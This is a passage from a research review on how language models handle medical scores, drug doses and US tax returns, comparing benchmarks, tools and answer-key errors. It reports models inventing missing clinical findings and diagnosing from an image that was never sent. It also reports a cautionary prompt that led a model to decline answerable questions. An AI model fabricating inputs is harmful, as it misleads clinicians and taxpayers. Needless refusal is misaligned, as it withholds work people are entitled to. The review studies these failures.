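If a model uses the wrong formula and also misreads the creatinine, the second measure counts only the formula error, so it tends to make early steps look worse than later ones.

Under this grading, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. The drop shows that many answers the benchmark accepts rest on a faulty step, but it also reflects a stricter tolerance for the final answer. Wang and colleagues replaced the 5% tolerance with a much narrower one that depends on how many decimal places the model gives. An answer of 10.65, for instance, has to be within 0.005 of the correct value.

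The wide tolerance can hide the use of a wrong formula, as in one of the benchmark's examples. A man has a blood sodium of 127 and a very high glucose of 527, and the question asks for his glucose-corrected sodium. The correct calculation is 127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.2. The model instead calculated 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.4, which passed because the benchmark accepts answers from 130.4 to 144.1. That range is wider than the normal range for sodium, roughly 135 to 145, so a model that answered 140 without using the note would also have passed.

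The wrong coefficient, 0.016, is the coefficient of an older published correction, so the model more likely mixed up two real rules than invented a number, although Wang and colleagues call it a hallucination. The missing "− 100" is harder to explain as a mix-up, because both rules include it. Wang and colleagues put choosing the wrong formula and inventing one in the same error category, "formula misselection or hallucination", so we can't use their counts to measure how often models fabricate rules.

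### Formulas and code, separately and together

Wang and colleagues also built MedRaC, a system that looks up the relevant formula in a library, adds it to the prompt and has the model write a Python program for the calculation. Accuracy was 64.68% with both components, 53.09% without code and 25.64% without formula retrieval. They do not name the model in this comparison, but GPT-4o-mini is the only model they tested whose scores combine to 64.68%. Its scores for step-by-step reasoning, with neither retrieved formulas nor code, combine to about 31%.

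Code raised accuracy by almost 12 points when the model had the formula. Without the formula, code apparently lowered accuracy by about 5 points, though this comparison is rougher because the prompts also differed. Writing a program may be harder for a weak model than explaining a calculation.

*From Scores to Steps* reports in its text that the formula was correct in 7.34% of cases without retrieval, but its table gives 46.49%. The table must be correct, because its figures are consistent with each other. Without retrieval, 74.36% of cases failed, and the formula was the first error in 71.96% of those. The formula was therefore wrong in 53.51% of all cases and correct in the other 46.49%. The 7.34% is the share of cases in which the formula was *wrong* with retrieval.

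According to the same study's abstract, MedRaC improves accuracy "from 16.35% up to 53.19%". The second figure is the largest gain in percentage points, achieved by the small model Phi-4-mini, but the clinical audit lists it as the system's accuracy.

For Llama 3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues counted the types of error under all four combinations. One answer can contain several errors.

| Type of error | Neither | Code only | Formulas only | Both |
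|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or distorted formula | 757 | 776 | 211 | 170 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 91 | 318 | 74 |
| Required input left out | 308 | 430 | 142 | 131 |
| Wrong value taken from the note | 301 | 416 | 213 | 237 |
| Finding misinterpreted | 305 | 318 | 238 | 223 |

Code removed most of the arithmetic errors but left the formula errors unchanged. Formulas removed most of the formula errors and more than half of the omitted inputs, but only a quarter of the arithmetic errors. In this model, then, poor recall and inexact arithmetic are separate faults with separate remedies, even within one profession. Neither remedy much reduced the number of misinterpreted findings, such as reading "trace ascites" (a little fluid in the abdomen) as none.

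The measured size of the arithmetic problem depends on which model judges the steps, though. When a DeepSeek model graded them, removing code raised the share of failures that began with the calculation from 3.23% to 31.88%. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the share rose only from 2.69% to 7.02%. Wang and colleagues found that code helped with all three judges they tried, but the judges' estimates of how many clinical errors are arithmetic differed widely.

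### Supplying the rule

The audit tested the simplest remedy, pasting the calculator's specification into the prompt. The score of GLM-4.6V, another mid-range Zhipu model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5% on the 1,100 cases of the corrected release. GLM-4.7's score rose from 36.0% to 85.5% on a sample of 275. Adding detailed instructions on how to extract the values and calculate made almost no further difference.

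The audit uses these results to divide the difficulty of the benchmark into three parts. Recall of the rule accounts for about 30 percentage points, arithmetic precision for 5 to 13, and extraction for 3 to 5. The recall figure is a direct measurement for one model. The arithmetic figure is much less certain, because it comes from comparing the GLM models with GPT-5.2-Thinking, a far stronger model from OpenAI that could also search the web and use tools. A stronger model also reads notes better, so some of the difficulty the audit attributes to arithmetic may come from extraction.

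The audit also estimates the highest score a model could reach. GLM-4.6V, with the specification and the extra instructions, answered 902 cases correctly and 198 incorrectly. GPT-5.2-Thinking then solved 140 of the 198. If it could also solve the other 902, it would score 1,042 out of 1,100, or 94.7%. Of the 58 cases it missed, 19 had faulty reference answers or similar problems and 10 were ambiguous. Counting all of those as correct gives 97.4%.

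No single model achieved either score. GPT-5.2-Thinking never attempted the 902 cases, and its assessment of its own errors informed the audit of the 58 it missed. Artus Krohn-Grimberghe carried out the audit alone, relying heavily on language models. He reports that both GLM models could run Python without being told to, and suspects that GLM-4.6V sometimes did. If so, its 51.9% does not measure unaided arithmetic, and the 30-point gain shows what the rule adds for a model that may already have been using Python.

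### Controlled comparisons from 2026

Two studies from 2026 separate the steps more carefully. In *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) gave two Qwen2.5 models the correct formula and input values, so the models only had to carry out the calculation. They either did the arithmetic themselves or wrote a program for it. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.02% with its own arithmetic and 75.31% with code, a difference that could easily be chance. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 83.47% with its own arithmetic and 90.53% with code. The small model Phi-3.5-mini scored about 4 points higher with code, while Mistral-7B scored almost 8 points lower.

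Removing the formula hurt performance more. With the correct values but no formula, the larger Qwen model scored only 49.82%, though it also saw a shortened version of the note. When it had to recall the formula, extract the values and write the program, it scored 44.71%.

Ocampo Osorio and colleagues also tested a library of 22 calculators written by hand. With correct inputs, the library was right on all 440 cases it covered, while the larger model's programs were right on 98.64% of them. When the model had to extract the library's inputs from the note, accuracy was still 97.50%. These calculators all use laboratory values, body measurements or dates, which are fairly easy to find in a note.

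In the second study, *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 wrote one reusable program for each of the 55 calculators. A small fine-tuned model, Qwen3-8B, then read each note and filled in the inputs. This arrangement scored 86.73%, compared with 69.46% when the small model produced the answer itself.

GPT-5.5 is a much stronger model than most of those above, yet the programs it wrote from memory gave the right answer in only 74.45% of cases, even with correct inputs. When it could look up the rules and repair its programs against worked examples, they were right in 94.91% of cases. Part of this gain may come from learning the benchmark's conventions for rounding, units and missing values rather than from better medical knowledge, because each repair used eight of the benchmark's training cases.

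Zhong and colleagues traced 80 of the remaining 146 errors to extraction and 66 to the programs. One patient was taking atorvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, but the small model did not infer that he had high cholesterol, so his HEART score (for chest pain) was one point too low. Another program looked for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", found it inside the longer word and converted the dose of the wrong steroid. A correct program would have fixed the steroid dose but not the HEART score, because the HEART program applied the right rule to a wrong input.

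Zhong and colleagues also quote a score of 86.24% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a Python interpreter. That is practically equal to their own result, so strong models may no longer need such an elaborate setup.

Code may also help models find the relevant information in a record. *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* compared two ways of training the same small model, Llama 3-8B, on MedCalc-Bench. The model scored 33.37% after training on answers and 54.39% after training on programs. On a separate task, counting abnormal readings in intensive-care records, training on programs raised the share of relevant readings the model found from 52.39% to 82.10%. Finding a reading involves no arithmetic, so the benefit of code in such experiments isn't a reliable measure of how bad the model's arithmetic was.

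Giving a model a rule helps only if it is the right rule. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues flagged 16 of the 55 calculators over concerns about their version, use or coefficients. Current guidelines have replaced four of those 16. They also found that 28 of the 55 formula texts they had planned to give the models were wrong or incomplete, and corrected them before the final runs. A model that follows an outdated formula in its prompt will produce an outdated result, and a benchmark based on the same formula will count that result as correct.

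### When an input is missing

In all these experiments, the model is supposed to find the inputs in the note. Real notes often lack some of them, and the model may well invent the missing values.

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 16 clinical scores, leaving out any score a model could not first explain correctly. A simple example is CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or over, and two for a previous stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

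Suppose the notes describe a 78-year-old with high blood pressure and don't mention diabetes. The patient already has 2 points, so the risk is high with or without diabetes. For a 70-year-old with high blood pressure, no heart failure and no previous stroke, the risk is high only if the patient has diabetes. In general, let S_min and S_max be the lowest and highest totals that the missing items allow, and T the threshold. The notes are enough to classify the risk if S_min ≥ T or S_max < T, but not if S_min < T ≤ S_max.

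The models could answer "met", "not met" or "unable to determine". They were right 93% to 100% of the time when the note had complete information, but 11% to 64% of the time when it lacked the information needed to decide. GPT-5.2 did worst on these incomplete notes. Asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 11% to 57%.

A physician classified 125 wrong answers from the step-by-step condition. In 102 of them, the model had assumed a plausible value for a missing item and reached a firm conclusion. It often treated a finding as absent when the note did not mention it.

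This is close to the missing-input test described earlier, and it rules out two of the candidate causes fairly well, because the models knew the scores and added up the points correctly when they had all the facts. They failed to recognise that a fact was missing and that it mattered. The count of 102 answers does not separate fabrications, such as "the patient has no diabetes" when the record does not say so, from stated assumptions, such as "assuming no diabetes".

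A strong warning against guessing, which described wrong answers as extremely harmful, raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from 64% to 86% on questions that an incomplete note left open. But its score fell from 81% to 62% on questions that an incomplete note did settle, because it now declined to answer some of them. Across models and prompts, better results on one kind of question tended to go with worse results on the other. The warning seems to have made models more cautious in general without making them better at telling which missing facts matter. The cases were synthetic, and with only 94 of them, small differences between models mean little.

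Models may fill in missing findings because they are rewarded for guessing. *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) points out that MedCalc-Bench, for example, treats a finding that the note does not mention as absent or normal. A model that replies that it cannot tell gets no credit. Models may also have learned from medical text to take silence to mean "no", since doctors often record only the findings they consider relevant. That assumption is reasonable for many notes but dangerous for others.

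Vera Zúñiga, an emergency physician, measured the convention's negative effects. He created 1,200 synthetic emergency cases for six calculators and had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, mark every input as present, absent or unknown, with a supporting quotation from the note. A conventional program then calculated the score's possible range. If the range crossed a threshold, the program asked a simulated doctor about the inputs that could change the result.

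This system put 99.4% of patients in the correct risk category and asked fewer than one question per case on average. When it treated unknown inputs as normal, its accuracy fell to 91.2%, and it put 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category. The 8.5% figure depends on the study's design, because Vera Zúñiga arranged for the notes to leave the category open in half of the cases.

He also applied the method to 584 published case reports from MedCalc-Bench. Only 52% contained enough information to settle the risk category, and for the HEART score only 13% did. Treating missing findings as normal, which is the benchmark's convention, gave the correct category for 69% of the reports. For the rest, a model that follows this convention gives a definite but wrong category without making any error in arithmetic or recall.

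Recent models can do better when they are allowed to ask questions. Claude Opus 5.5, working alone with the same calculators and the same simulated doctor, was correct in 99.6% of cases and answered too early in only 0.2%. When the doctor sometimes gave wrong or vague answers, the model answered too early in 2.7% of cases, while the program never did. When "unknown" was an option, Claude Haiku 4.5 recorded an unmentioned finding as absent only about once in 45 cases. These notes are tidier than real ones, and a model from the same family wrote them. Still, the contrast with *ClinDet-Bench* suggests that whether models invent missing inputs depends heavily on what the task allows.

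### Diagnoses from an image that was never sent

*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study, tested a more extreme gap. It asked three models to describe a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a skin mole and give a final diagnosis, but attached no image. Most of the prompts gave the patient's age, sex and race. The models invented a diagnosis in 18% of about 11,700 responses and declined in the rest, according to the university's own account, *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026).

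Individual models differed widely from the average. Vohra's reported rates imply that GPT-5.4 produced roughly nine in ten of the invented diagnoses, while Gemini 3.1 Pro produced hardly any. Claude Opus 4.7 declined to diagnose in most situations, but it diagnosed melanoma in 94% of responses to a 65-year-old white man asking about a "skin mole". When Vohra changed "mole" to "lesion", it declined every time. GPT-5.4 gave much the same diagnoses with either word. Vohra concludes that these are several distinct failures that look similar.

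In 62 of its 94 melanoma responses, Claude wrote in the explanation that there was no image but still named a disease in the diagnosis field. A hospital system that stored only that field would record the diagnosis without the warning. The same could happen with a calculator if a model writes that the weight is missing but still fills in a number for the dose.

These are clear fabrications, and none involves a calculation, so they weigh against the idea that models invent things because a task requires specialised arithmetic. We cannot infer from them how often models invent an input such as a patient's weight. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, and the models had to reply in a fixed format with a field for the diagnosis, although they could leave it empty. The false statement gave the models some reason to respond as if the image existed, so 18% is a poor estimate for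 ordinary use.

### Simulations and clinical use

Every failure rate in this section comes from a test. Some tests use published case reports of real patients and others use invented patients, but no doctor acted on the model's answer in any of them. For example, 8.5% of Vera Zúñiga's simulated patients were placed in a risk category that was too low, but no real patient went without treatment for a heart attack as a result. A rate of harm would also depend on how often doctors use a model in place of a validated calculator, whether they check the result, and whether the error is large enough to change a decision.

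Ye and colleagues note that when Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare in January 2026, it reported results on two medical benchmarks, one of which was MedCalc-Bench. The company reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 61.3% on it with long reasoning and Python. That probably understates how often the model was right, because the original answer key contained errors. But the score could also overstate how safe the model would be on a ward, because the benchmark supplies a readable note and a well-defined question, and counts a confident answer as correct when the note does not support it.

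To trace a real dosing or scoring error to one of the steps, an investigator would need the note, the prompt, the model's full answer, a log of any program it ran, and the dose the patient received. A dose that is too high because the model used last year's creatinine looks the same as one that is too high because it recalled the wrong formula, but the two errors would need different fixes to prevent a repeat.

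## Income tax returns

A tax return shows more of the working than a drug dose does. It has many intermediate results, each on its own numbered line, so a grader can often see where a calculation first went wrong. The standard is also stricter, because the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) expects every line to be right.

Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025), who work for the tax software company Column Tax, tested whether models could meet that standard in *TaxCalcBench*. They used 51 invented taxpayers with fairly simple federal returns for 2024, involving wages, self-employment, investments and the common credits. The benchmark covers only the tax calculation, not the earlier steps of collecting documents and entering their contents into software. The model received every fact it needed, already labelled, plus short instructions for the lines of Form 1040, the main federal form. It had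 to recall the supporting forms from training.

Four models attempted each return four times at each of five reasoning budgets. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. At the lowest budget, it got 32.35% of returns entirely correct and 80.91% of lines correct. It got 81.22% of lines correct at a different setting.

### From lines to whole returns

The published percentages are consistent with 19 graded lines per return. If errors had been independent and equally likely on every line, the formula *pⁿ* would give 0.8091¹⁹, so only about 1.8% of returns would have been entirely correct. Gemini got 66 of 204 attempts entirely correct, about 18 times as many. The other 138 attempts contained its 740 wrong lines, an average of 5.4 each.

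One reason is that most lines on a tax form depend on earlier ones. If line 16, the tax on the taxpayer's income, is $3 too low, then line 18, line 22 (after credits), line 24 (total tax) and the final refund or amount owed are usually off by $3 too. That one mistake makes five lines wrong, which is close to Gemini's average for a failed attempt. Bock and colleagues also attribute the gap to single mistakes that cascade through the return.

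Cascades probably explain only part of why errors are concentrated in certain returns, because some returns are harder than others. The models reliably failed on parts of the law with complicated eligibility rules, such as the Child Tax Credit and the Earned Income Tax Credit. Returns involving those rules would contain more errors even if no error caused another.

The line score is a poor measure of how many separate mistakes a model makes. A model that gets line 16 wrong also loses credit for several later lines, even if it adds and subtracts correctly on them.

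### The tax table and other mistakes

The most common small error concerns line 16 itself. In one example, a taxpayer who files as head of household has a taxable income of $26,000. Claude Opus 4 applied the tax brackets, which charge 10% on the first $16,550 and 12% on the remaining $9,450:

$1,655 + $1,134 = $2,789

The arithmetic and the brackets are correct. But the IRS instructions require anyone with a taxable income below $100,000 to use a printed tax table, and the table gives $2,792. Each row covers $50 of income. The figure in the row from $26,000 to $26,050 matches the tax on the midpoint, $26,025, and is $3 more than the tax on $26,000.

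This is an error of rule selection. The model used a real rule that applies only to higher incomes, and a calculator would have given the same answer of $2,789. The difference in tax is never large. In the 22% bracket, the highest that matters for most people who must use the table, half a row changes the tax by $5.50. Bock and colleagues therefore also report a lenient score that accepts any line within $5 of the correct amount. On that score, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 106 of its 204 attempts right instead of 66, and they attribute most of the improvement to the tax table.

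A second example involves the premium tax credit, which helps people pay for health insurance bought through a government marketplace. The credit depends on household income as a percentage of the federal poverty level. Gemini 2.5 Flash divided an income of $28,125 by a poverty level of $15,060 and got 186.75%. It should have used $14,580, which gives 192.9%. The mistake made the taxpayer look slightly poorer and so entitled to a larger credit.

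Bock and colleagues do not say where the model got $15,060, but it is the 2024 federal poverty guideline for a person living alone. The premium tax credit for 2024 uses the 2023 guideline, $14,580. The model therefore used the wrong version of a real rule rather than inventing a number, an error models also make with kidney equations.

The same answer does contain fabricated form layouts. Gemini presented a Form 8962 with income on line 1, household size on line 2 and the percentage on line 3. The real form begins with household size, and its line 3 is household income. The model also produced a version of Schedule 2 that doesn't match the official form. Bock and colleagues rightly say that the model hallucinated the line numbers. But the false labels did not affect the percentage, which was wrong because the model used a real poverty level that was not the correct one.

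A third taxpayer earned $1,222 in interest and paid a $1,212 penalty for withdrawing savings early. Claude Sonnet 4 subtracted the penalty from the interest and reported $10 of taxable interest. The form requires the full $1,222 on that line, with the penalty deducted separately on Schedule 1. On the same return, the model had to report 85% of $1,987 in Social Security benefits, which is $1,688.95 and rounds to $1,689. The model wrote $1,690.

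| Mistake | Step that failed | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets used in place of the tax table | Rule selection | Miscalculation |
| Poverty level for the wrong year | Rule selection | Miscalculation |
| False line labels on Form 8962 | Rule selection (recall of the form) | Fabrication |
| Penalty subtracted from interest | Rule selection | Miscalculation, though the model stated the subtraction as if it were the rule for that line |
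| 85% of $1,987 given as $1,690 | Execution | Miscalculation |

Only the last of these looks like an arithmetic slip, and it amounts to one dollar. Yet Bock and colleagues put the whole premium tax credit example under "calculation errors", a category they say covers most attempts. They picked these examples as illustrations, so the table doesn't show how common each kind of error is. But it does suggest that many of their calculation errors would remain even if the model used a calculator.

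The effect of extra reasoning supports the same conclusion, at least for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did not improve with a larger reasoning budget, and scored 30.88% at its highest setting. Claude Opus 4 did improve, from 7.84% of returns correct at its lowest setting to 27.45% at its second highest. Longer reasoning can fix a multiplication error, but it doesn't help when a model fails to use the tax table.

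### The same benchmark in 2026

*Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on a version of the benchmark for tax year 2025. Without tools, GPT-6 got 38% of returns entirely right, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each got 40%. This is surprisingly little progress on Gemini's 32.35%, given how much the same companies' models improved at mathematics over those fifteen months.

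The two years are not equally difficult, though, because Congress changed the tax law in 2025. For example, it raised the limit on the deduction for state and local taxes from $10,000 to $40,000, with a lower limit for people with high incomes. A model trained mostly on text about earlier years will tend to recall the old limit. Bock and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing models whose training data ran into 2025, after the 2024 rules were final.

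Web search raised GPT-6 from 38% to 66% and Claude Opus 5.5 from 40% to 64%, but Claude Fable 5.1 only from 40% to 48%. A search engine doesn't do arithmetic, so most of the gain for the first two models probably came from finding rules, amounts or tables that they had recalled wrongly or not at all. This is the clearest sign that poor recall is a major cause of failure on tax returns. The evidence is limited because the models already had some instructions, and Han and colleagues do not report what the models looked up.

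Some of the old small errors seem to remain. With search, GPT-6 got 78% of returns right on the lenient score, 12 points more than on the strict one. The tax table is an obvious possible source of these errors.

### Tests that allow more tools

Two other benchmarks from 2026 more closely resemble a tax professional's work. DAPLab's *TaxLab* (formerly TaxBench), a Columbia University project, consists of 55 invented federal returns for 2025. The model gets an empty workbook, tools to inspect and edit it, and a fixed collection of IRS guidance. A simulated taxpayer reveals some of the facts only in answer to a specific question. A certified public accountant reviewed every case and each of the 3,142 rules that a conventional program uses to produce the correct return.

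Claude Opus 5.5 got every graded field correct on the most returns (64.0%). Claude Fable 5.1 got the most individual fields right (91.9%) and most often reached the right final outcome (81.8%). Fable got at most 64.0% of returns fully correct, so at least 17.8% of its returns had the right outcome but at least one wrong field, which a taxpayer who looked only at the refund would not notice.

Access to the IRS documents raised GPT-6 Astra's share of fully correct returns by 7.3 percentage points, or about four cases in 55. The stronger models' remaining errors were concentrated in a few topics. Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical costs was 5.2 times its average. That deduction covers only costs above a percentage of the taxpayer's income, so it depends on much of the rest of the return.

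The held-back facts test how models handle missing inputs, as *ClinDet-Bench* did with clinical scores. A model that does not ask for the missing facts must either leave a gap or invent them. The results DAPLab has published so far do not count invented facts separately from other errors, so they do not show how often models invent facts.

Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (September 2026) is a test of research more than of filing. It has 193 private questions, about 60% of them on federal corporate tax, and the model writes a memo in reply. It can search the web, look up statutes and regulations by citation, fetch documents, query the ones it has saved and use a calculator. Another language model grades the memo against a checklist written by tax experts, with about 24 items on average. The score for each question is

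checklist score × (0.7 + 0.3 × share of citations that lead to a real, authoritative document)

and the checklist score is zero if the answer misses any item marked as essential. Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 77.64%, but it satisfied every item on only 49.22% of questions.

Nearly every model did best on the Numbers & Calculations category. The best score there was 87.97%, compared with 73.18% for questions about forms and filings. On one question, about how two states treat a credit for business partners, 11 of 18 models scored zero because they missed the same essential point about partners with credits from several businesses. When models have a calculator and access to the law, calculation does not seem to be the main difficulty, although the numerical questions may just be easier.

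| Test | Task | Tools | What counts as correct | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bock and colleagues, tax year 2024 | Calculate a simple personal return from complete facts | None | Every graded line | 32.35% |
| Han and colleagues, tax year 2025 | The same | Web search | Every graded line | 66% |
| DAPLab, tax year 2025 | Prepare a personal return and ask for missing facts | Workbook, IRS guidance, simulated taxpayer | Every graded field | 64.0% |
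| Vals AI | Answer a research question, mostly on corporate tax | Search, legal look-up, document tools, calculator | Weighted share of a checklist | 77.64% |

The last score in this table gives partial credit and the others do not, so the table does not show progress from 32% to 78%. The nearest score without partial credit for Vals AI's test is 49.22%, but it covers memos on corporate tax, where omitting a detail counts as a failure even if every figure is right. The 66% and 64.0% scores are not directly comparable either, because the tests used different taxpayers and only DAPLab's required models to notice that facts were missing.

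Models can still make errors on a tax test that is considered saturated. Vals AI has retired *TaxEval*, its older test of tax questions, because scores had stopped being informative, but the best score on it is 80.38%.

### Letting a program compute the tax

A developer can ask the model to describe the case in a formal language and have a conventional program calculate the tax. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, used Prolog, a programming language made up of facts and rules. A fact might be that Bob is Alice's dependent, and a rule might be that a taxpayer gets an exemption of $2,000 for herself and for each dependent. The program combines the two to calculate that Alice's exemptions total $4,000. It applies the rule the same way every time, and anyone who can read Prolog can check how it reached the answer.

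They tested this on 100 invented cases from SARA, a dataset built around nine sections of the US tax code that its developers had edited to remove ambiguity. They compared three arrangements:

- In the *direct* arrangement, the model reads the statutes and the facts and calculates the tax itself.
- In the *own program* arrangement, the model translates both the statutes and the facts into Prolog. If the program fails to run within ten seconds, the system refuses to answer.
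- In the *expert program* arrangement, people have already translated the statutes. The model translates only the facts, with five similar cases as examples.

The table gives the number of cases right, wrong and refused, followed by an estimated cost per return.

| Model | Direct | Own program | Expert program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0, $533 | 39 / 31 / 30, $229 | 87 / 8 / 5, $248 |
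| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0, $6,432 | 75 / 15 / 10, $47 | 81 / 13 / 6, $60 |
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0, $299 | 53 / 13 / 34, $123 | 86 / 9 / 5, $16 |

The model has the text of the law in all three arrangements, so poor recall cannot explain GPT-4.1's 52 wrong direct answers. The errors could still come from arithmetic, misreading the law or the facts, or losing track of a long procedure, and this experiment does not separate these causes. Moving the arithmetic into a program wasn't enough for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5, which got fewer cases right when they had to write the whole program. GPT-5 did worse mainly because some of its programs did not run. Of the 66 that ran, 53 (80%) were right, which is slightly better than its direct answers. The expert program helped all three models, though the worked examples may account for some of the improvement.

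The cost estimate is an attempt to weigh errors by their consequences. If *y* is the true tax and *ŷ* the model's answer, one return costs

- *ŷ* − *y* if the answer is too high, because the taxpayer overpays by that amount
- 0.2 × (*y* − *ŷ*) if the answer is too low by more than $5,000 and more than 10% of *y*, because the law then imposes a 20% penalty
- $270 if the system refuses, which is what the average American spends on filing
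- nothing otherwise.

The average cost over all cases is the lowest price at which a company could offer the service and pay for its mistakes. On this measure, the size of errors matters much more than their number. o3's 44 wrong direct answers cost about $643,000 in total, while its 15 wrong answers with its own program cost about $2,000. With the expert program, GPT-5's five refusals cost $1,350 and its nine wrong answers cost $228, for a total of $1,578.

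These figures are too uncertain to base a price on. A single large error can dominate the average, and the margin of error for GPT-4.1 with the expert program ($342) is larger than the estimate. The formula also assigns no cost to an underpayment of $4,000, although the taxpayer would still owe the money and probably interest. The estimate leaves out the cost of translating the statutes.

Another way to avoid some refusals and errors is to accept an answer only when two attempts agree. GPT-4.1 made no errors when its direct answer had to match the one from the expert program, but it answered only 47 of the 100 cases. At $270 per refusal, the 53 refusals cost an average of $143 per return.

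### Having the model write the tax software

Translating the whole tax code into software by hand is expensive. Han and colleagues put the cost of Direct File, the IRS's own filing system, at $16 million or more. They propose having a language model write the program once, from the official forms and instructions, and then using that program to compute any number of returns.

Their system first extracts every box from a form and creates an empty function for each one that needs a calculation. The model fills in the functions, and the system runs them on example returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program written by people, and compares the results box by box. The model rewrites the function for any box that differs, and the cycle repeats. The finished program has more than 10,000 lines. Han and colleagues then tested it on TaxCalcBench returns, which had not been used to build it. They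 also tried ordinary debugging, in which the model is told that the program went wrong but has to locate the fault itself. The table gives the percentage of 2025 returns that each model's program got entirely right.

| Model | First attempt | After ordinary debugging | After box-by-box repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5 | 95.0 | 85.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.0 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
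| Kimi K3 | 62.5 | 95.0 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5 | 37.5 | 95.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the main comparison, GPT-6 scored 66% with web search and 100% with a program. The program surely did better, but the exact size of the gap is doubtful. Han and colleagues say they used 51 returns, yet the 2025 percentages fit 50 returns for the models that answered directly and 40 for the programs, so the two groups may not have been tested on the same returns. The programs also had the benefit of official instructions and worked examples, so exact arithmetic can't explain the whole gain.

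Bock and colleagues found that a model answering directly often got a return right on one attempt and wrong on the next. A faulty program, by contrast, makes the same mistake every time. For tax year 2024, GPT-5.5's repaired program got 91.4% of boxes right but only 35.3% of returns, mainly because one bad function for line 35a, the refund, made the return wrong for every taxpayer who was due one. Such an error is easy to find and correct, but until someone fixes it, it affects far more people than an occasional slip.

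Passing a test does not prove a program correct either. The TaxCalcBench returns test only about 73% of the branches in the tax program, so a program with a perfect score could still have errors in the rest. Han and colleagues also compared 50 of the functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 with the reference versions. They proved 43 equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven gave different results. In six of the seven, the error was in the model's function. In the other, it was in the reference version, which assigned $400,000 to certain widowed taxpayers instead of the $200,000 specified in the instructions.

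Older models struggled to write even parts of tax software. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) reports scores above 95% for large models in five simpler tax scenarios, but at most 42% for Claude 3.5 in the hardest.

### Wrong answer keys

Tax benchmarks have some of the same problems as the clinical ones. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) examines RuleArena Tax, a benchmark that supplies the tax rules in the prompt. Line 22 of the form tells the taxpayer to subtract one amount from another and enter zero if the result is negative. The program that produced the reference answers did not replace negative results with zero. In one case it subtracted $8,192 from $7,102, carried forward −$1,090, and concluded that the taxpayer was due a $387 refund. A model that followed the rule would find that the taxpayer owes $703 and be marked wrong. Correcting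 this error changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

Xiao and Cai found a worse fault in how LegalBench, a collection of legal tests, grades 96 of the SARA cases. Its scoring program deletes decimal points before reading a number, so $259,487.13 becomes $25,948,713. When they corrected the scoring and regraded the same answers, the share accepted rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. The original scores had made the models look barely able to calculate tax. The fault does not affect the original SARA answers, so it does not undermine the results of Jurayj and colleagues.

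A program can also reach the right answer through faulty logic. One reference program in another benchmark, DeonticBench, calculates exemptions for Alice, who should get $2,000 for herself and $2,000 for her father, Bob. The program counts Bob twice and Alice not at all, which still gives the correct total of $4,000. If Bob stopped being her dependent, the program would give her no exemption.

### Tax engines inside chatbots

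Chatbots can now pass tax calculations to commercial software, which is essentially the expert program arrangement sold as a product. Anthropic's directory page *Aiwyn Tax (formerly Column Tax)* describes a connector that lets users give Claude their tax documents and get back a completed Form 1040, calculated by Aiwyn's tax engine. According to the page, that engine has filed more than a million returns.

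Aiwyn bought Column Tax in December 2025, so the company behind TaxCalcBench now sells the remedy that its paper recommends. That is a good reason to look for independent evidence, and Han and colleagues provide some. In their tests, the newest models also got most returns wrong when they worked without tools.

The tax engine depends on the facts it receives, and the language model still has to take those from the documents. micro1, an AI company that publishes its own benchmark, tested models on preparing complete returns from source documents. The models copied simple items, such as the wages on an employer's form, correctly only about half the time, and did worse on later calculations that used those values. A tax engine should prevent most of the later errors, but not the copying errors. If Claude enters $5,000 in wages when the form shows $50,000, the engine will correctly calculate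 the tax for $5,000, and the return will be wrong.

As with the clinical tests, none of these scores measures errors in actual use. Real users may forget a document or misdescribe their household, but they may also notice an implausible refund. Users of a connector like Aiwyn's can check the amounts that the chatbot sent to the engine against the original documents, which takes much less time than recalculating the return.

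## Sentencing levels, diagnosis codes and filing deadlines

A tax form numbers its lines, so the preparer can see which step comes next. People using the manuals for federal sentencing and hospital coding have to work out the steps themselves from hundreds of pages. But the arithmetic is simpler, since an offence level is a sum of small whole numbers and choosing diagnosis codes involves almost none.

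*Tasks over Application Manuals* (Soni, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on both tasks, using the same four methods for each. GPT-5 produced the right set of codes for at most 1% of patients and the right offence level in at most 15.5% of criminal cases. Both tasks involve so little arithmetic that arithmetic errors can't explain failure rates this high.

### One model and two manuals

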